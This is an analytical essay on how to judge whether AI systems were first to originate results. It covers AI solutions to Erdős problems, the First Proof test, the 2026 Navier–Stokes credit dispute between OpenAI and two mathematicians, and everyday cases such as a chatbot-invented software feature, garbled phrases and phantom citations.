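Problem 397 is easy enough to follow in full. Let *C*(*m*) be the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*, so that *C*(2) = 6 and *C*(3) = 20. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products from such numbers, with a different *m* each time. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards

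*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*) · *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1).

For *k* = 3 this becomes *C*(3) · *C*(4) · *C*(50) = *C*(2) · *C*(6) · *C*(49). Since *C*(50) is 3.96 times *C*(49), dividing both sides by *C*(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, both equal to 5,544. The general proof takes only a few lines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
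| 2012 | The selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team includes essentially the same question |
| 2–9 December 2025 | Aletheia finds its solution, which DeepMind does not yet publish |
| January 2026 | Users of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof program made by the company Harmonic, announce the same solution |
| Later | Somebody notices the match with the Chinese test |

Feng and colleagues say internal logs could verify the date of their solution, but they are content to cede priority. The logs could help show which AI system was first, but they can't show that an AI came before people, because the test is thirteen years older.

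It is unclear whether either system originated the solution. Both reached the same formula, as they might well have if both had trained on a solution to the 2012 question. Olympiad problems are popular, and people discuss them at length online. But an easy problem may also have one natural solution that anyone competent would find, and one person on the forum that preserves the test called the question "too easy". Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the Erdős results of that January were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit.

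### Problem 281 and a different proof

An AI solution to problem 281 also seemed new until somebody found an older solution in the literature. The two solutions are different, so whether the AI's was new depends on what counts as the idea. A person published the answer to Erdős's question first, but nobody has found an earlier version of the AI's proof.

Feng and colleagues list Problem 281, along with 1026, 397 and 333, among the AI-assisted results that turned out to be redundant, but they still include 281 in their table of new results by AI. Both entries can be right, because the AI's solution is of little use to someone who only wants to know the answer to 281, but a new proof of a known result can interest mathematicians if its method may work elsewhere.

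The different proof is also some evidence about premise 4. A model that had memorised the older solution would probably have reproduced its argument. The model could still have taken the new argument from a text about another problem.

The proof of problem 281 was new, although the answer was already known. In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to find a new answer, to problem 728, by a largely old method. Nobody could find an earlier solution, but Barreto stresses that this proof and those of 205, 401 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments. The proofs of 401, 728 and 729 appear to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, and the proof of 205 resembles an informal argument that van Doorn had posted on the site.

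### How many claims have stood

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey, gives two slightly different counts for each of its categories.

| Kind of contribution | Entries |
|---|---|
| AI with no significant human help, no comparable literature found | 57 or 61 |
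| AI with no significant human help, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 or 25 |
| AI with no significant human help, building on literature already known | 37 or 38 |
| Significant work by both people and AI | 116 or 132 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 77 or 84 |

The first two rows contain the results that could at first have seemed entirely new. People later found comparable literature for about 29% or 30% of them, depending on the count. "Comparable" may mean less than the same solution, so the AI may still have been first in some of these cases. The share could easily rise, because an entry moves from the first row to the second whenever somebody finds an older source, and the newest entries have had the least time for that to happen.

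These claims failed so often partly because of the kind of problems AI systems could solve. Feng and colleagues say people's own results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way. They think many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. If a problem takes only a few lines of standard algebra, somebody may well have solved it in passing, and a short remark in a paper about something else is very hard to find.

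Specialists would have noticed a published solution to a famous problem, because many of them have looked for one. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list. The conjecture limits how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's counterexample used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians checked and published an explanation of the argument. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the argument to a leading journal without hesitation.

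This result has held up. People improved on it within weeks, but that doesn't affect who was first. In notes from November 2026, Liu records disputes over credit for some other AI results but mentions none over this one. A forgotten disproof is also less likely because most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so a published disproof would have surprised them.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

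They also explain why "already in the literature" is a matter of degree, using Tao's phrase "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". At one extreme, the training data contains the whole solution and the model reproduces it. In less extreme cases, the model applies or recombines known results, which can be legitimate research. Even experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

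Their remedy is to test models on problems that are open and well known. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it, and the models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300, GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five.

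One of the five is problem 1, which Erdős first considered in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed if no two groups of them may have the same sum. Astra disproved his conjecture, on which mathematicians had published a series of partial results. The argument that no earlier solution existed still rests on an empty search, but it is much stronger than one based on a label on an obscure problem, because the people most likely to know of a solution had been looking for decades.

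The repeated attempts also give a little evidence about whether Astra originated its proofs. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think these disproofs contain three distinct arguments. A model reciting one stored proof would be less likely to vary so much. But its two disproofs of problem 1, the more famous result, seem essentially the same, so this evidence is weaker there.

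Some announced totals have shrunk for reasons unrelated to older sources. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported solving nine of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, four of which the team had unambiguously resolved. The others were variants, single parts of a problem or questions of interpretation.

### Other fields and newer models

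Figures such as 30% or "five out of nine" describe a collection with many forgotten questions and an unusually active group of people searching for the answers, so they shouldn't be taken as the general rate at which claims for AI fail. In a field where fewer people search, fewer claims will fail, even if just as many are false.

Even within mathematics, the figures vary with what people count. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports on AI solutions to problems about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space. Of 709 sets of solution files, 140 were for questions the literature had already answered and 116 were for questions whose answers followed from it, 36% in total. The researchers warn that their searches were not exhaustive. Unlike DeepMind's nine, these solutions had not all passed a careful human check, so the two rates measure different things.

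Newer models can solve better-known problems, for which an overlooked human solution is less likely, so a failure rate from December 2025 is probably too pessimistic for their best results. But they may also have trained on solutions by earlier models. The collection *OpenFrontiers* (2026) includes 110 research problems with known solutions. The published material credits an AI with the key mathematics for 55 of them, including 41 of the 76 whose solutions appeared after June 2026. A later model could repeat one of these solutions from its training data. A search for an older human source would then find nothing, even though the model had not worked out the solution itself.

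## Unpublished human work: First Proof and the Navier–Stokes dispute

The older solutions to the Erdős problems were public but hard to find. A public search cannot find a proof in a private notebook, because no archive holds it. The chance *d* that the search would find such a proof is therefore zero, and a search that finds nothing does not change the probability that the proof exists.

A proof that exists only as a private draft doesn't affect precedence, because it hasn't circulated. It can affect origination, because its author may have typed it into a chatbot, or described it to a colleague who told someone who then wrote a prompt.

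### Ten questions with encrypted answers

In *First Proof*, published in February 2026, eleven mathematicians (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their own research to test whether AI systems could answer them without an earlier human source. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each question and believed that no answer had ever appeared online, in a talk or in any public forum. They posted encrypted answers and released the readable versions about a week later, on 13 February. In the meantime, anyone could put the questions to an AI system, with web search allowed.

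But two of the answers had public precursors. An archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, contained a sketch for the first question. That question is whether, for a probability distribution over very rough random fields, adding a fixed smooth function to every field changes which events have probability zero. A nearly identical proof already existed for the ninth question, which is about arrays of numbers computed from 3 × 4 matrices.

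Encrypting the answers kept people and crawlers from reading those copies before 13 February. It also fixed the answers, much as a published hash would have, so the mathematicians couldn't quietly improve them after seeing what the AI systems produced. But encryption didn't hide other copies, such as an old page on Hairer's site, or other people's papers. For those, the test depended on the mathematicians' memories and their knowledge of the literature.

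Two out of ten is a high rate for questions that specialists had chosen because they thought the answers were unpublished. With so few questions, the true rate could be between about 3% and 56%. The authors had tried roughly 20 candidates on Gemini and GPT models and kept only questions for which the AI had not revealed an existing answer, but this check missed the two forerunners.

An AI answer to the ninth question from that week can't have been first. Whether an AI answer to the first question was first depends on how the idea is described, since a sketch may contain the main idea of a proof but not all of its steps. The existence of earlier work on either question doesn't show that a particular system copied it.

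The trial runs also gave the questions to two AI companies. Abouzaid and colleagues switched off the option to share their chats for training, but knew that Google would keep them for three days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of OpenAI's terms, the company could keep a chat longer after removing the details that linked it to its author. They also mention FrontierMath, another private collection, which OpenAI funded and can partly access, including solutions, so an AI provider can hold answers that have not been published.

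### Four theorems about fluids

The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 concerns unpublished work that its authors had put into an AI company's product. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an external force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Setting *ν* = 0 gives the Euler equations. A "blow-up" is a motion that starts smoothly but reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Whether this can happen in the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

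News reports often speak of one solution, but the two sides announced different theorems.

| | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes (with viscosity) | OpenAI, 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November |

Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) describes Anthropic itself as working with academics on the problem. But Buckmaster says the collaboration was purely personal, and Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* also describes Alpöge as working in a personal capacity.

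A proof for forced Euler doesn't settle forced Navier–Stokes, because even a little friction can change a fluid's behaviour completely. A blow-up without a force is a stronger result than one with a force, and it also counts as a "blow-up with a smooth force" because a force of zero is smooth. In that narrow sense, OpenAI's Euler theorem establishes the same result as the pair's, but OpenAI's agents reached it later.

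Both sides drew heavily on published work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a new approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and by 2023 he and his adviser Diego Córdoba had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up. Their construction adds layers to a flow. As Tao (2026) explains, each new layer is a small, localised, high-frequency correction. The slower motion amplifies this correction exponentially until it dominates just before the blow-up, and the next layer then does the same. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many such forces was rough. The prize problem requires a smooth total force, so this gap remained.

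### The dates and who vouches for them

| Date (2026) | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain blow-up for Euler with a smooth force | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its agents | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour, without naming a theorem | Buckmaster |
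| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a proof for forced Navier–Stokes | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI's Lean check ends, and the two sides talk | Both |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Alpöge and Buckmaster release their results | Public record |
| 8 September, morning | OpenAI releases its proof | Public record |

OpenAI's dates come from its post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They fit the durations given there, 88 hours for the proof and 17 for the Lean check, because 105 hours before 6 September is late on the 1st or early on the 2nd. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) instead gives 28 August as the date the agents started. Training of the model began that day, so someone probably confused the two events. The difference matters because, on Semafor's date, the agents would have started four days before OpenAI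 heard the rumour.

Both sides agree that OpenAI's staff sent the first prompt after news of Buckmaster's work reached the company. Buckmaster says the staff accepted this after some delay. OpenAI had little reason to invent an order of events that makes it look suspicious.

Tao's post, timestamped 04:27 UTC on 8 September, is outside evidence that the pair's results were public by then. That was 9:27 pm on the 7th in California and 12:27 am on the 8th in New York, on Buckmaster's side of the country.

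### What each date would establish

The August dates support the pair's claim to the forced Euler theorem. If the dates are right, OpenAI's agents can't have influenced the proof, because nobody had started them yet. OpenAI accepts the pair's priority for this theorem. But the August proof did not circulate until 7 September, so by itself it isn't evidence of what the public could have known before then.

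Buckmaster says that language models generated the proof of the forced Euler result, and that he and Alpöge spent the following weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. Measured strictly, then, an AI output from 15 August came before any human circulation of the result. That doesn't establish that the models originated the idea, because people had chosen the problem, the models were working from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme, and two mathematicians were directing them.

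Buckmaster's August dates come from his own account, but outside evidence probably exists. He says the pair put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. If OpenAI still has records of those sessions, they could confirm when the drafts existed.

For forced Navier–Stokes, the important dates are 5 and 6 September. Buckmaster's account gives them some support. He says OpenAI told him on the 6th that it had a proof and texted Alpöge the exact statement. OpenAI described a proof of about 100 pages, and the write-up it posted two days later has 166. The conversation therefore dates the claim but not the finished text. A signed timestamp on the Lean files, of the kind described earlier, would have dated the proof as well.

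Nobody is known to have circulated a blow-up result for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force before then, and Alpöge and Buckmaster didn't claim to have one. They believed they had proved an easier version with weaker friction, but they hadn't finished checking the proof or released it. So OpenAI's agents appear to have precedence for this theorem, and the twelve hours between the two releases don't affect this. The dispute is over origination, meaning whether the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI's system or the people running it.

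Similar methods are weak evidence on that question. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem quite differently from the pair but used a similar method for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even if the methods are close, both sides could have got them from the Spanish mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers may well have been in the saved copy of the internet that OpenAI's agents could read. A detail that appears in the pair's drafts and OpenAI's proof, but nowhere in the published programme, would be much better evidence of copying.

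### How a rumour can pass on a direction

A person can help someone solve a problem without giving them any part of the solution. Knowing that the problem has been solved justifies putting more effort into it, and someone who also knows whether the claim was proved or disproved only has to work in that direction.

Suppose a company divides 12,000 agents equally among the six Millennium problems that were still open, and treats each problem as having two possible answers. Each answer would get 1,000 agents. If the company then heard a rumour that Navier–Stokes had been solved and that the answer was a blow-up, it could put all 12,000 agents on that answer, even if the rumour contained no mathematics.

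A hint to use a smooth force could narrow the search further. Most researchers study fluids with no external force, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else was trying to solve the prize problem with a smooth one. He says a model given only the problem statement would not find this direction within a few days. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI concentrated on forcing after learning of the pair's work.

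OpenAI gives a different reason. It says that on 1 September it heard that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and decided to try its new model on all the open ones. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four versions of it. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that smoothness can break down, with an outside force allowed. OpenAI gave the smoothness versions and the breakdown versions to separate groups of agents. A group working on version C would therefore have read about the force in the problem statement itself.

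OpenAI says it moved agents to Navier–Stokes because of its own success with Euler. Nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to produce an Euler blow-up with no force, probably finishing on 3 or 4 September. OpenAI gave this result to the agents it moved, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to pass the most useful findings between them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

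The possibility of a blow-up was also public knowledge. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* was online by June, so OpenAI didn't need a rumour to know that people were trying to make the equations break down. But it could have learned from a rumour that somebody had succeeded, and perhaps how.

The rumour was also wrong. OpenAI says that by 6 September it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it learned the result was for forced Euler only when it talked to them. *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a weaker source from eChai Ventures, reports that a widely read public version of the rumour credited Claude with solving Navier–Stokes. A false rumour like this can still lead a company to the right problem.

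It would help to know when OpenAI's staff first connected the rumour with Navier–Stokes, and whether anyone mentioned forcing before the agents did. Reading the prompts, all of which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair, would settle part of this. But the prompts wouldn't record a conversation in which somebody suggested moving agents from one problem to another. Buckmaster says that on the call OpenAI first told him the model had simply received the problem statement, and only gradually told him about the easier problems, the team of people and the prompts written by Codex. OpenAI's post describes all of these.

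The agents' messages could show where forcing or the layered construction first came up, but there are 2.7 million of them for Navier–Stokes alone. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person 7,500 hours, so any examiner would have to search them for particular ideas.

### Whether the pair's sessions reached the model

The other way the pair's work could have reached the model is through training. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

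OpenAI states in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The post also contains the widely reported admission that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though OpenAI calls this unlikely. Willison quotes the same wording on his blog, so there is no sign that OpenAI has since changed the sentence.

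The following evening OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. The three assurances cover different things.

| OpenAI's position | Whose data | Period | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accessed no specific user data to solve the problem | Any user's | No limit given | Looking up data during the effort |
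| It can't rule out an indirect contribution, though this is unlikely | Both men's | No limit given | General improvement of its models |
| An influence is impossible | Buckmaster's Codex prompts | About 9 July to 9 September | Any, including training |

The second and third positions are compatible. If both are right, that leaves anything Alpöge typed into OpenAI's products and whatever either man entered before July. The August proof falls within the two months, but the earlier drafts don't, and Buckmaster says the project had been going for most of a year. Those drafts could have contained the strategy and some preliminary results, but not the finished Euler proof.

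De-identifying a session protects the user's privacy but leaves the mathematics in place. A model trained on a draft about smooth forces would learn the same thing whether or not Buckmaster's name was on it.

Whether OpenAI may train on a session depends on the account. Axios reports that by default the company doesn't train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Buckmaster says he paid for his group's tools from his research funds, but that doesn't show what kind of account or settings the pair had.

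The timing allows for influence through training, since the new model's training began on 28 August and was still going on in September, but this is not evidence that any influence occurred. Records of which user sessions entered the training data, and when, would be evidence. Only OpenAI can search those records, and its post gives no training cutoff for the model.

Buckmaster says that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data, that he had not seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote, and that he is accusing no one. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who spoke to him, denies that the company used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The two also disagree over credit, though that dispute has no bearing on where the proof came from. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off a paper, which Bubeck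 disputes. In Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory".

### From September to December

Later arguments were partly about whether OpenAI had answered the right question. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett says the proof appears to be eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. In mid-October, the Irish Times reported that experts found the proof hard to read and that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI's process amounted to plagiarism.

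On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that the pair again published before they had finished editing, because they feared others would overtake them. Nobody outside the team had checked the claim when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

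If the November proof is right, it doesn't change who was first with a forced blow-up, because OpenAI's proof had already been public for ten weeks. The question of influence is now whether the pair learned from OpenAI's proof, rather than the reverse. The dates allow for that, but the pair could also have continued from their own unpublished work on the easier version.

By December 2026 the question about the pair's data was still open, and nobody seemed to have published an independent search of OpenAI's training data for their drafts. In *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, written in November, Im (2026) finds the concern plausible despite OpenAI's denials, but doubts that the law offers researchers much help. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not its ideas, a company writes its own terms of service, and trade-secret law may not cover what a researcher types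 into a chatbot, as the plaintiff in *Trinidad v. OpenAI* found.

On the same day in November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Within hours, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil disclosed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that the draft was unfinished, with substantive gaps.

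Several colleagues had read Masullo's draft, but others had no way to find it, so a search of public sources on 19 November would probably have missed it. Its argument was also incomplete and may not count as a proof of the hypothesis. The draft therefore doesn't threaten the precedence of Alpöge and Claude's proof. Neither Understanding AI nor Defector suggests that any of Masullo's work reached Claude.

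### An enzyme system and a bacterial puzzle

In biology, a model's output can match results that a laboratory has left unpublished for years. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, its complaint is more direct than Buckmaster's. He doesn't know whether his drafts reached OpenAI's model, but the Copenhagen researchers say they gave Claude their findings. Claude's output could still have come before any publication, but the model would not have originated the findings the group gave it. The full conversation, with its timestamps and any files, would show which parts of the discovery the researchers supplied and which Claude added. If Anthropic's result came from a separate conversation, the group would also have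 to show how its findings reached that conversation, for example through training.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of cooperating agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested it by asking how certain genetic elements spread between different species of bacteria, which they had already worked out in the laboratory but not yet published. These elements build a protective shell but need a tail from a virus to get into a cell. The team had found that the elements can use tails from viruses that infect other species, and the system's top-ranked hypothesis was essentially the same.

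This test was less clean than it at first looked. The answer was not in print, but the system had the team's 2023 paper, which showed that the elements take tails from viruses. Whether the hypothesis was new depends on how it is described. The 2023 paper already included the idea that the elements spread by taking viruses' tails, but as far as anyone has shown, the idea that they reach new hosts by taking tails from viruses of different species was only in the laboratory's unpublished results.

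The system therefore had a much smaller step to make than the years of laboratory work might suggest. It may have worked out that step itself, since the earlier paper did not state the conclusion. The laboratory had the answer first and, unlike the system, had tested it by experiment, but the system gave its answer before the laboratory's result was public.

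## Phrases, names and false facts in everyday use

People who knew the old papers often caught mistaken claims about the Erdős problems quickly. Nobody keeps a comparable list of character names, odd phrases or rumours about websites. Outside science, often just one curious person with a search engine looks for an earlier human source, so the evidence for premise 3 is usually weaker.

Everyday cases are more useful for premise 5, that people who state the idea got it from the AI. Two mathematicians can reach the same theorem independently because it is true, but people are less likely to arrive independently at the same false or meaningless statement. Finding such a statement in two places is therefore a better reason to suspect a connection.

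### A music feature that ChatGPT made up

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into scores people can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, the site's founder, Holovaty (2025), describes finding strange images in the scanner's error logs in the months before July 2025. Users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, which represents guitar music with keyboard characters. The scanner couldn't read it. After several weeks he tried ChatGPT himself and found it telling people to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. New users kept arriving expecting this feature, so the company built an importer.

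This is unusually good evidence of influence because users uploaded the ChatGPT output itself while following its advice, and it is hard to think of another reason to upload a picture of a chat to a sheet-music scanner. Researchers normally have to infer a connection between an AI output and a similar human statement. ChatGPT also influenced the company, since Holovaty says he built the importer because of what ChatGPT was telling people. The main weakness is that all of this comes from one person, who doesn't say how many users were involved. The upload time of the first screenshot in the error logs would give a latest possible date for ChatGPT's claim.

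Whether ChatGPT was first depends on how the idea is described. Nobody could have truthfully announced the importer before Soundslice built it, and ChatGPT certainly described the feature before the company offered it. But a guitarist could have wrongly told a forum in 2019 that Soundslice accepted ASCII tablature. Holovaty knows what his software could do, but not necessarily what people said about it, and he doesn't report searching for such posts. ChatGPT might have learned the claim from one of them, or confused Soundslice with another program. It is therefore plausible that ChatGPT made the claim before any person did, but this hasn't been tested, and we don't know whether the claim originated with ChatGPT.

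Holovaty also says that, to his knowledge, his company was the first to build a feature because ChatGPT wrongly told people it existed. He is right to qualify this claim, since he reports no search for earlier cases here either.

### A phrase older than the models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" looks like something a chatbot would invent, because scanning electron microscopy is a real technique but there is no vegetative kind. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a website that reports on withdrawn research, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for discussing papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, searched Google Scholar and found more examples, mostly in papers with Iranian authors. He suspected that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a badly scanned 1959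 article.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s, where the scanning process had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Separately, two Iranian papers had used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

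| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950s | A journal prints the two articles whose columns a scan later runs together |
| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the phrase |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| 2022 | A journal publishes the paper that the chemist flags in November |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | Google Scholar finds the phrase in 22 papers |

People had therefore put the phrase in print before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed, so neither model produced it first. The scanned articles are from the 1950s and so are older than the Iranian papers, but the false phrase appeared only when the articles were scanned.

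Even the dates of human uses need some care. One reader of the Retraction Watch article pointed to a 2020 abstract that contained the phrase, and another noticed that the phrase was on the journal's web page but not in the PDF. The web text may be a separate translation or a later edit, so the 2020 date doesn't establish when the phrase appeared there.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. That inference is reasonable, but GPT-3 was also far larger than the older models and may have been better at memorizing rare phrases.

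These tests make it plausible that models spread the error to later papers, but they don't show that it happened. A model that completes a familiar passage with the phrase won't necessarily suggest it to someone writing a new paper. The paper that drew attention to the phrase came out before ChatGPT, and Iranian authors could have kept making the same translation mistake without a chatbot. An Elsevier editor defended the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", so some authors may have copied it because it seemed to make sense. An author's drafts or chat histories could show whether a model supplied the phrase for a particular paper.

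### A paper that nobody wrote

Chatbots also invent references to papers. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes a manuscript submitted in December 2025 to a journal he edits. It credited him with a 2021 paper, "Education governance and datafication", that he never wrote. According to Digital Humanities Now's summary of the same title, he then used Google Scholar to follow the non-existent paper through a growing number of articles that cite it.

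*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) examines a version of the title credited to Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay, a librarian, thinks people may have made the early mistakes without a chatbot, for instance by confusing two real works, since Williamson and Piattoeva published on related topics in 2019 and 2020.

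He also warns that the citing papers come from very poor sources and may have the wrong dates. The reference's publication year provides a partial check. The reference circulates with a year of 2021 or 2022, so if a paper citing it is dated 2019, the date is probably wrong or somebody changed the text later. Nobody has produced an early, dated AI output containing the reference. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether an AI or a person used it first.

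The reference's spread doesn't show that a chatbot was involved either. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes a reference invented only to show authors how to format citations in Elsevier's style. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a citation database, cited it as if it were real. By November 2019 the count had passed 500, according to Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019). People spread it by copying references without looking them up.

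Search tools can make an invented paper look more credible. When Google Scholar finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry for the missing work and count its citations. Authors then find the entry and cite the paper. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the Williamson reference, he got the answer that the paper existed, along with a web page from a journal that had cited it. A paid version sometimes found a Bluesky post exposing the fake. Once people and chatbots can both get the reference from the web, a chatbot's answer from 2025 is no evidence of where the reference began.

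A copied reference usually keeps its details, but this one varies. The manuscript Williamson received named only him as author and gave the year as 2021. The reference list of *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) names both authors, a different journal and the year 2022. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the same reference. The study found that models build such citations from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Williamson writes about education and data, so a model could have produced the title many times for different users, as could a person relying on memory.

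Larger surveys show how common invented references are, but give less evidence of their origin. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit by Columbia University researchers of 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, containing 126 million references. Their program compared each reference with the record for its claimed identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the remaining references. About 0.36% of papers in 2026 had fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

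The audit begins after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how often people invented or garbled references before then. A rising rate since 2023 suggests that chatbots are responsible for many of the new errors, because there is no obvious reason for people to have suddenly become so much more careless. But the rate doesn't identify the source of any particular reference.

### The career of Elara Voss

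The name Elara Voss may be the best everyday candidate for AI precedence. A chatbot asked for a science-fiction story is quite likely to name the heroine Dr Elara Voss and make her a physicist on the verge of a discovery. Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, found 62 books on Amazon credited to an author called Elara Voss, and hundreds more with a character of that name on Amazon and other self-publishing sites. The books included romances, word puzzles and a travel guide to Kraków.

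The earliest example Read found was a sketch of "Dr. Elara Voss" posted in August 2023 by a Twitter account devoted to AI storytelling. He says that nobody in the United States has the name and that no character in any book had it before 2023. Because the evidence is a post rather than a log, it doesn't prove that a model wrote the sketch, though the account's subject makes this likely. Some people have suggested that GPT-3.5 was already using the name in late 2022, but Read found no dated example.

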